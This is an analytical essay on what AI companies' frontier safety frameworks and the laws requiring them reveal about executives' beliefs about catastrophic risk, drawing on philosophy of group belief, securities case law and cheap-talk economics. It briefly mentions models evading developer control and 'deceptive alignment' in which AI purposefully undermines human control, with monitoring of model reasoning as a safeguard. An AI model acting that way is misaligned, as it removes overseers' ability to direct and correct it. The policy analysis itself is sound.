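# What Corporate AI Safety Documents Reveal About Executives' Beliefs About Risk

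## What are these documents, and which promises and laws produced them?

A frontier safety framework ("framework") is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include help with biological weapons, damaging cyberattacks, and a model escaping its makers' control. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish a framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023, before any of the rules below existed. Since then, a voluntary international promise, a European code and three American state laws have called for such documents.

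A safety framework is one of the few places where a company discusses catastrophe in its own name, so it may be evidence of what its executives believe. The strength of that evidence depends partly on what the framework contains and who required those contents.

### The anatomy of a framework

Most frameworks have the same basic structure. The company lists a few risk categories, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each category, it sets one or more capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which it promises to add safeguards or halt. It describes the tests, or evaluations, that will show whether a model has reached a threshold, and the safeguards that then apply. It also names the people or committees who decide whether a model goes ahead.

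Suppose a company writes that a model reaches a risk threshold when it can give someone without specialist training expert-level help in making a biological weapon. This threshold is an illustration, though California's law uses very similar words. During training, the company runs cheap automated tests at set points, for instance each time the computing power used passes a certain amount. If the scores rise, it runs slower and more expensive tests. In red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to give dangerous instructions. Researchers may also run an uplift study, in which some volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model's help and others without it.

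If the model crosses the line, the company needs two safeguards. Safety measures limit what users can get from the model. The company trains it to refuse, filters requests and watches accounts for misuse. Security measures protect the model weights, a trained model's numerical parameters, because a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Somebody then has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release.

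A threshold can look precise on paper and still leave the company to settle most of what matters later, in a meeting. For example, the company has to decide how much help counts as "expert-level" and how close a test score can come to the threshold before it treats the threshold as crossed.

### The Seoul commitments

The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during a summit it co-hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies signed initially, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and more had joined by February 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

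Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Companies also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and describe how safeguards would keep risks below the thresholds. They also had to say in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold anyway. In the extreme, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

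This promise is less remarkable than it looks alone, because the companies define the thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" and, "as appropriate", from their home governments. The commitments do not list the risks that a framework must cover. A threshold may be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a breach has occurred. A company can therefore meet the commitments with high thresholds, even though it has promised much less than a company that sets low ones.

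The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons. There is no regulator or penalty, so a signatory that misses the deadline risks little more than embarrassment.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act, unlike the Seoul text, is law. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market, and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers can use the EU Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared the Code, the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, and signing it is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it.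 xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with frameworks. Meta signed the Seoul text but is not listed as a signatory of the Code.

The Code's legal force is indirect. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025) points out that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. But a signatory that stops following it loses its easiest proof of compliance with the Act, which is binding. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the Commission's AI Office can enforce those rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

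The Safety and Security chapter is far more prescriptive than the Seoul text. Signatories must follow a process to identify the systemic risks their model poses, and they must always address four specified risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control (people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model) and harmful manipulation (a model distorts people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale). A signatory must address all four even if its executives find one far-fetched, so a new category in a framework after July 2025 may reflect this requirement rather than their beliefs.

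According to the copy of the chapter at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must use the framework to describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would require. They must also say who is responsible for what, and whether governments or other outside bodies have any influence on the decision to proceed. Each update needs a changelog that records how and why the text changed. Unusually, for each risk with tiers, signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions.

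Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. The chapter allows either a numerical range or a single word such as "moderate".

Most of this goes to the regulator. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of the company confirming it, along with a report on each model. Companies only have to publish summarised versions "as necessary", according to the text reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs who led the drafting. In a statement included in the same edition, the chairs say they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies.

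Signatories commit to deciding whether to proceed with or halt the development, sale or use of a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. Each company again sets its own criteria for "acceptable", but it now has to justify them to a regulator.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, the year before. An analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) calls the 2025 bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch", with transparency as the main tool. A bill analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold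 for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million.

The statute's framework requirement applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (ten times the European threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the full text.

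The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of three ways:

- the model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
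- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harmful manipulation, the fourth European risk, is not there. The definition also excludes information that is already publicly accessible elsewhere in similar form.

A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights, internal governance, and risks from the company's internal use of its models. A developer that fails to comply with its framework is liable to a civil penalty, so the company's own commitments are legally binding. The statute does not set the thresholds itself or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

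If a company copies "we will not develop or deploy" from the Seoul promise into its Californian framework, the state's Attorney General can enforce that voluntary pledge in court. The pledge stays voluntary if the company leaves the sentence out or softens it. The company can also change the text later, provided it publishes any material change within 30 days and justifies it.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models, about how the company manages that risk, and (for large developers) about whether it follows its framework. The law makes an exception for good-faith statements, provided they were also reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so sincerity does not excuse an unreasonable claim. The company's actual beliefs matter only under this exception, and only for statements it chose or had to make.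 No provision requires executives to quantify their concerns about risk.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in scope, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. It prohibited deployments that posed risks of critical harm, according to the summary in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the original provisions with ones close to California's. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary from the law firm Morrison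 Foerster.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and no longer contains the ban on deployment. Its definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework topics match California's almost word for word. But New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they *handle* each topic, while California requires them to describe how they *approach* it. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

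Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), or on 7 July according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Latham & Watkins report that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting a year later. These include the duty to write and publish the framework, which begins on 1 January 2028 under the enacted text (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

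The law also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, which neither California nor New York requires. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, these audits should eventually produce outside evidence on whether companies do what they wrote, but they will not establish whether the thresholds were sensible.

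Illinois's maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed before enactment lists failure to have the audit done among the punishable violations.

| Rule | Date | Whom it binds | What the company must write | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024; frameworks due by February 2025 | Companies that signed | A framework with thresholds for intolerable risk and a plan for models that reach them | No legal penalty |
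| EU Code of Practice (Safety and Security chapter) | 10 July 2025; AI Office can enforce the AI Act from August 2026 (new models) or August 2027 (existing ones) | Companies that signed; the Act itself also binds those that did not | A framework with risk tiers, safeguards, timeline estimates and a changelog; a report on each model | Nothing under the Code alone; the company is exposed to enforcement of the Act |
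| SB 53 (California) | In force 1 January 2026 | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A framework on ten topics, with reasons for material changes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force 1 January 2027 | Same size tests; models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same ten topics, "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |
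| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Same size tests | The same ten topics, plus a published yearly audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation |

### The parts of a risk belief

Executives' beliefs about AI risk have at least five parts: how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, how soon it would happen, how far anyone can prevent it, and whether their own company can help prevent it or will make things worse. People who agree on one of these can disagree completely on the others.

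Executives with very different beliefs about risk could sincerely sign the same biological threshold. Suppose a company's framework commits it not to release a model that can give an untrained person expert-level help with a biological weapon until safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. One executive signs because she expects somebody to attempt an attack within two years and trusts the safeguards to stop most attempts. A second thinks an attack is very unlikely for decades because the laboratory work is hard even with a chatbot's help, but believes the death toll could be so high that a modest precaution is worth the money. A third expects an attack soon and doubts that one company's safeguards will achieve much while rivals release similar models, but he would still rather not be the one who supplied the instructions.

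Two executives could approve identical frameworks even if one thinks an attack without safeguards is ten times as likely as the other does. Let *p* be the probability of an attack without safeguards, *r* the share of that probability that the safeguards remove, and *L* the harm an attack would do. The expected harm avoided is *p* × *r* × *L*. If one executive puts *p* at 10% and thinks the safeguards remove a tenth of it, the expected harm avoided is 1% of *L*. It is also 1% of *L* for a colleague who puts *p* at 1% and thinks the safeguards work perfectly, so both should be willing to spend the same amount on them.

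The sentence in the example is also conditional. It commits the company to an action if a model has a certain capability, and a person could make that promise while believing almost anything about what would happen without that action.

The rules reveal more about some parts of an executive's belief about risk than others. The EU Code requires companies to estimate likelihood and severity, if only in a word, and to give a date range for reaching the next risk tier. These estimates are closer to statements of belief than anything else the five rules require, though the public may see only a summary of them. The state laws quantify severity, but legislators chose the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion, which don't show how bad an executive thinks things could get. Companies address preventability indirectly, by describing their safeguards and reviewing whether they are adequate. None of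 the five rules requires a company to say whether the world is safer with it operating. An executive who privately thinks the world would be safer if the company shut down could approve the same fully compliant framework as one who thinks the world badly needs the company at the front of the field.

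## Whose belief does a company document express?

An executive can approve a framework without sharing its views or even reading it. Companies use "we" in these documents. In the February 2025 version of its framework, for example, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote "we believe" before claiming that automated monitoring of a model's written reasoning is an effective safeguard against a model that could undermine human control. Someone drafted that sentence, others reviewed it, and some person or committee had the authority to publish it.

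A reader who concludes that the chief executive believes p because the company states p is assuming that the company believes what it states and that the chief executive shares that belief, but either assumption can be wrong.

### Can a company believe what its leaders do not?

The simplest theory, which philosophers call the summative account, is that a group believes something when all or most of its members do. L. Jonathan Cohen, who held a version of it, thought that when people say a nation believes something, they normally mean, figuratively, that most of its members or most of its official representatives believe it. If he was right, and the same goes for companies, a sincere framework would roughly indicate what most of the people entitled to speak for the company believe.

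The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued against this view since the 1980s. Gilbert and Pilchman give a counterexample in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees out of politeness. When Fred comes along grumbling about the weather, Karen tells him that "we" think it's a lovely day. Her report seems correct even if neither she nor Joe privately thinks the day is lovely.

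Gilbert explains this as a joint commitment between Joe and Karen. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) writes that people create one when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know that everyone has done so. After that, nobody can normally withdraw alone. On this account, a group believes p if its members are jointly committed to believe p "as a body", which means speaking and acting so that together they imitate a single person who believes p. A member who denies p while speaking as one of the group breaks an obligation to the others, who are entitled to rebuke him. He may still say that he personally doubts p.

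This definition does not require any member to believe p, either before or after the group does. Gilbert and Pilchman mention people who go along to end the discussion or to curry favour with someone powerful. But they think a member with no earlier opinion will probably come to believe what he is committed to saying. They also describe groups whose members commit in advance to whatever their leader says on some subject, so that a member can be bound to a view without knowing what it is. In a large company, it is often the senior people who delegate, by authorising a policy team to settle the company's position. They are then bound by a text that some of them may not have read.

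Christian List and Philip Pettit arrive at a similar gap through the arithmetic of voting. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from legal theory. A court of three judges must find a defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges see the case like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
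| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable. But if the court votes on the contract and the breach separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it finds the defendant liable. Voting directly on liability avoids that outcome, but the court then rejects liability even though a majority accepts each of the premises that imply it.

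In List and Pettit's next example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. If the group bases its decision on the majority view of each claim, it will make the sacrifice anyway.

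Their theorem generalises the problem. No voting procedure can guarantee that a group's judgments will be complete and consistent if it treats all members alike, handles every proposition by the same rule and accepts any combination of rational individual views. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group which keeps its judgments consistent, overruling its members where necessary, can be an agent with attitudes of its own.

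Decisions under a safety framework can have the same structure. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires staff who recommend releasing a model to make the case that safeguards have reduced its risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. If three executives each doubted a different one of these claims, each would personally hold the model back. But if they voted on each claim separately, every claim would pass two to one, and they would release the model with paperwork recording that it had met all three conditions. Microsoft does not say that its executives vote, and a single decision-maker would avoid the problem. Still, a group can produce a coherent and well-argued document whose conclusion none of its members accepts.

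The judgments in List and Pettit's model are also all-or-nothing. A judge who is 55% sure there was a breach and a judge who is 99% sure both vote yes. Most sentences in a framework are all-or-nothing too, so they would not show differences in confidence even if every executive agreed with them.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks that accounts like Gilbert's separate a group's belief too far from what its members think. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she argues that a group believes something when a significant share of its operative members believe it and their combined reasons are not seriously incoherent. Operative members are roughly those whose position gives them a say in what the group does. Shokri, in an article on the same debate, classes Lackey's view as "modified summativism".

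One of Lackey's main arguments uses a hypothetical tobacco company whose directors all believe that smoking is dangerous but agree, for financial reasons, that the company's official position will be that it is safe. If agreeing on a position were enough for group belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and could not be lying in them. She thinks it is obviously lying. On her definition, a group lies when it states something it believes is false and intends to deceive people about it. Assertion requires much less than belief, because an authorised spokesperson can assert something for the group whatever its members think.

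Lackey's account seems the most useful of the three for reading frameworks. A framework contains the company's assertions, but the company's beliefs depend on what certain people think, so the document can't establish those beliefs by itself. Even on this account, the company can believe something its chief executive doesn't. He is surely an operative member, but it is sufficient that enough of his colleagues believe it.

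### Believing a claim and accepting it

This dispute is partly about whether "belief" is the right word for what a company has. Cohen, whose definitions Gilbert and Pilchman discuss, held that to believe p is to be disposed to feel that p is true, while to accept p is to adopt a policy of using p as a premise in some context, "whether or not one feels it to be true that p". A defence lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and still refuse to accept it as a premise in her closing speech.

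Gilbert and Pilchman list other contrasts that later philosophers have drawn between belief and acceptance. People can choose to accept a claim because it is useful, but they can't believe at will, and their beliefs respond to evidence. An executive can accept a claim in a policy meeting and ignore it at home, whereas she keeps a belief in both settings, and it ought to fit with her other beliefs. Unlike acceptance, belief also comes in degrees.

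Cohen thought that organisations typically accept premises rather than hold beliefs. In *Collective belief and acceptance*, Wray (2001) similarly argues against Gilbert that groups adopt the attitudes she describes as a means to their goals, so these attitudes are a kind of acceptance. Wray warns that anyone who mistakes them for beliefs will see groups changing their minds for irrelevant reasons and think the groups irrational. For example, if a company adds a risk category to its framework shortly after a law requires one, the timing is strange if the framework expresses the company's beliefs, but it is normal for a company to change its policy to comply with a law.

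Gilbert disagrees, although in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) she called her own account the "joint acceptance" model. She and Pilchman reply that only the agent who accepts a claim can will that acceptance, and that some groups do not exist until they share a view. Six strangers in a train compartment become a group by murmuring their agreement that it is stuffy, so no group existed beforehand to will anything. Gilbert and Pilchman make a similar point about an existing group, a philosophy department whose members murmur that a meeting has gone on long enough. Both are good examples of informal agreement, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a company believes its framework, because the company already existed and adopted the text deliberately, after drafting and review. A framework therefore looks like a clear case of acceptance, whatever is true of groups in general.

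The February 2025 version of Google's framework had a section on "deceptive alignment", which it defined as the risk of AI systems purposefully undermining human control. Google DeepMind wrote that "we do not express any opinion here about how likely it is" for this to arise, and that the section was meant to prepare for the possibility. This is reasonable, since people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. A reader who took the section as a sign that Google's leaders expected deceptive models would be attributing to them an opinion that the company had expressly declined to give.

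### Who reviews and approves the documents

The companies say little about who writes their frameworks and more about who applies them. The executive who approves a model's release may have had no part in writing the framework.

At Microsoft, the test results and the recommendation go to the Executive Officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme "(or their delegates)", who make the final decision. They must also assess whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce its risks. The Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update before the company adopts it, and the framework is subject to internal audit and board oversight. The section repeats the words about delegates each time it mentions the officers, so Microsoft could comply fully with the text and release a model without any executive officer having looked at the evidence.

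Amazon requires its testing team to report any result above a capability threshold to the Chief Security Officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the model development team, whose product is at stake. "Senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and makes a go/no-go decision. Amazon thanks METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for feedback during the framework's development, so some of the thinking in it may have come from outside the company. Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year but does not say who approves the changes. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, a report on one of the company's models, lists seven authors from its responsible AI team, so the people who do the testing are easier to identify.

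Google's framework has become less specific over time about who makes these decisions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council would approve plans for dealing with a model near a threshold. The next version, in September 2025, had no governance section. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has a one-paragraph governance section (section 4). It describes a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" with legal, compliance and safety reviews, but does not name a committee or an officer. Elsewhere, the document leaves deployment decisions to "the appropriate governance function". An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section "thin", which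 seems fair.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published two months before version 3.1, identifies Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases. It also describes an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Google does not say that either body approved the framework's wording. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, signed the report's foreword.

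None of the three frameworks gives the chief executive, by title, any role in writing the text, approving it or deciding on a release. The chief executives may have read every line, but the documents don't establish that they did.

A chief executive can usually stop the company from publishing a document. Microsoft and Amazon have had public AI safety frameworks since February 2025, so their chief executives presumably found them tolerable, or at least not worth blocking. That is compatible with almost any belief about the risks. The text is better evidence about the beliefs of people with a stated part in reviewing it, such as Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, though even they may have been judging whether the position was workable for the company.

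### "We believe" in American courts

Judges face this problem in practice when investors sue over a company's published opinion. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

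Kagan described three ways in which an opinion can still mislead:

- The speaker does not hold it. "We believe" asserts at least that the speaker believes.
- It contains a false fact. A company might say it believes its televisions are the sharpest on the market because of a patented technology, when it does not use that technology.
- It leaves out facts about how the speaker formed the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have assumed something different. Kagan's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer.

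As a hypothetical example, Google's 2025 sentence about automated monitoring would mislead by this reasoning if the responsible people at Google did not believe it, or if it included an invented test result. It could also mislead if the company had never tested such a monitor, or knew of tests that had gone badly. An outsider has the best chance of proving that kind of omission, because company records can show what tests the company ran, and nobody has to establish what an executive privately thought. Omnicare's statement appeared in a registration statement, which a company files before selling securities to the public. A framework is not a registration statement, though appeals courts have since applied the reasoning to other statements to investors.

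The Supreme Court did not have to decide whose belief counted as Omnicare's, because the pension funds had not accused anyone of insincerity. Lower courts have faced that question in fraud cases. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it, rather than the combined knowledge of everyone in the company. Under that approach, a chief executive's private doubts count against the company only if he was involved in making the statement.

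The Seventh Circuit was somewhat more flexible in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). It imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court could infer that somebody senior had approved the announcement knowing it was false, even if the court couldn't identify that person. This reasoning works for a falsehood that any senior person would notice, but few sentences in a safety framework would be that easy to recognize as false if they were.

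Courts dismiss many complaints about corporate language at an early stage because they consider the words puffery, the legal term for statements too vague for an investor to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer after Medicare regulators penalised it for compliance failures. They cited its code of ethics, in which senior executives affirmed the importance of integrity and compliance, and general statements in its annual reports about having compliance policies. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal and treated the code as a textbook example of puffery.

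Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, wrote a preface to the company's ethics code and resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the code. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), the Ninth Circuit still found no false statement, because a code of ethics expresses what a company aspires to and doesn't promise that everyone lives up to it. The judges also reasoned that since securities regulations call for companies to publish such codes, publishing one could hardly have affected a reasonable investor's decision.

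Frameworks contain language of this kind alongside firmer commitments. Amazon's statement that it will "take responsibility for mitigating the risks of our technology" would probably fit in Cigna's code. Its commitment not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards is more definite, though "appropriate" leaves Amazon a good deal of discretion. Company lawyers have an obvious reason to prefer vaguer sentences, and California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gives them another. So when a framework is full of "may" and "as appropriate", a reader can't tell whether the wording reflects the executives' uncertainty or the lawyers' caution.

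A signed statement makes clear whose view it is supposed to express, without any theory of group belief. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published one sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, and the heads of several AI companies signed it as individuals. But a signed statement can still be too vague to reveal what the signer believes. Hurd signed his preface, and the court found nothing in it definite enough to be false. The 2023 sentence commits its signers to more, because an executive who thought extinction from AI was a fantasy would have been signing something he disagreed with.

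## When can a statement reveal what its author believes?

An executive who thought extinction from AI was a fantasy could still have signed the 2023 statement if he expected his signature to help his company. Since the 1970s, economists have studied situations like this, in which a person cares how others will act on what he tells them about his knowledge or beliefs. How much others can learn from him depends mainly on how far his interests differ from theirs and on what happens to him if he misleads them.

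Statements are least likely to reveal beliefs when they are cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that even these messages can be informative. In their example, Sally applies to a company that has a demanding job and an undemanding one but can't observe her ability. Suppose she would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high, and overwhelmed in the demanding one if it is low. She will then tell the truth, and the company can believe her because a mismatch would hurt them both. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

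This outcome is called pooling. Senders with different beliefs or abilities all send the same message, so readers can't use it to tell them apart. A company that wants to reassure regulators, regardless of what its leaders privately think, has the same problem as Sally when she wants the better-paid job whatever her ability.

### How much a biased sender can convey

Most executives probably agree with their readers about some things and not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what cheap talk can achieve in that situation. In their model, a *sender* observes the *state*, a number that the *receiver* doesn't know, and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

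For a framework, let the state be how seriously a company's leader takes loss of control, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (extremely seriously). The receiver is a regulator choosing how strict to be, also from 0 to 1. At first she considers every level of concern equally likely, and she wants her strictness to match the leader's concern because she thinks he is well informed. He wants her strictness to equal his concern plus a *bias*, *b*. A positive bias means he wants stricter rules than she would choose if she knew how concerned he was, perhaps because his rivals would struggle to comply. Each loses the square of the difference between the strictness she chooses and the strictness they want, and both know *b*.

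The leader can't credibly report an exact number. If the regulator believed his reports, a leader with a concern of 0.5 and a bias of 0.1 would report 0.6. If she subtracted 0.1 from every report, he would add another 0.1. But they can still communicate in broad categories. Suppose he says "low" when his concern is below some cut-off *t* and "high" when it is above. The regulator then picks the midpoint of the range he reports, which is *t*/2 for "low" and (1 + *t*)/2 for "high".

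A leader whose concern is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages. If he preferred "high", leaders slightly below the cut-off would prefer it too, and they would switch. His ideal action, *t* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's two responses:

*t* + *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + 1/4

*t* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. The regulator chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A leader at 0.2 would prefer 0.3, but exaggerating would get him 0.65, which is much too strict for him, so he truthfully says "low". With a bias of 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero. At or above that level, no leader says "low", so the regulator learns nothing from his statement.

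A smaller bias allows more categories. The online tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* gives the general rule for the cut-offs, *t*(k+1) = 2*t*(k) − *t*(k−1) + 4*b*, which makes each category wider than the one below it by 4*b*. Three categories fit between 0 and 1 at a bias of 0.05, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47, but not at a bias of 0.1. Both sides do better on average when the leader uses more categories, according to Sobel's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007).

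The categories also differ in width. When the leader's bias is toward overstating, "low" covers only 0 to 0.3, while "high" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. When the leader wants the regulator to be more relaxed than the regulator would choose to be, "high" is the more precise message. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, assumes this second kind of bias, and the same algebra then gives a cut-off of 1/2 + 2*b*, or 0.7 for a bias of 0.1. If that leader admits to high concern, the regulator can place the leader in the top 30% of the range. Readers are therefore right to pay more attention when a company makes an admission that seems to go against its interests.

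The model always has another equilibrium, in which the leader's message carries no information and the regulator ignores it. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd when the two share a language and have some interests in common, though the mathematics allows it. The limit of 0.25 applies to a single message, and Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, show that a long exchange can convey some information at biases up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. A regulator who can question a company in several meetings may therefore learn more than someone who only reads its website.

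Vague wording may reflect the executives' uncertainty or the lawyers' caution, as the previous section explained. This model adds a third possible reason, that vague statements may be the only credible ones. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) mention in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that Jeremy Stein used the same idea to explain why the Federal Reserve's announcements about future monetary policy can be credible but not completely precise.

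### One document and several audiences

Frameworks have other readers besides regulators. Investors look for signs of liability or delay, and customers want to know that the product is safe. Safety researchers considering a job at the company may want to see that its leaders are worried. A company can't tell each group something different in one public document.

Farrell and Gibbons model this with two audiences and two possible states. For each audience and state, they ask how much the sender gains if that audience believes the truth rather than the opposite. Here is an invented example, in which a negative number means that the leader would rather mislead them:

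| | Investors | Safety researchers | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader is worried | −3 | +4 | +1 |
| Leader is not worried | +4 | −2 | +2 |

In private, he would tell investors that he isn't worried and researchers that he is, whatever he thought, so neither group should believe him. In public, both groups hear the same statement, and he has to consider the total, which is positive in both rows, so he tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only because his stakes depend on whether he is worried. In the example, a worried leader needs the researchers more than an unworried one does. If he wanted the same mix of reactions whether or not he was worried, he would nearly always send the same message.

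A second audience can also ruin honest communication, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. Suppose the leader would gain 2 from telling a regulator the truth, whether or not he is worried, so he would be honest with her in private. If investors are also listening, a worried leader who tells the truth gains 2 from the regulator but loses 3 from the investors. He therefore claims not to be worried, and the public statement no longer reveals what he believes. For the same reason, the unredacted framework that the AI Office receives under the EU Code could be more candid than the public summary, as well as more detailed.

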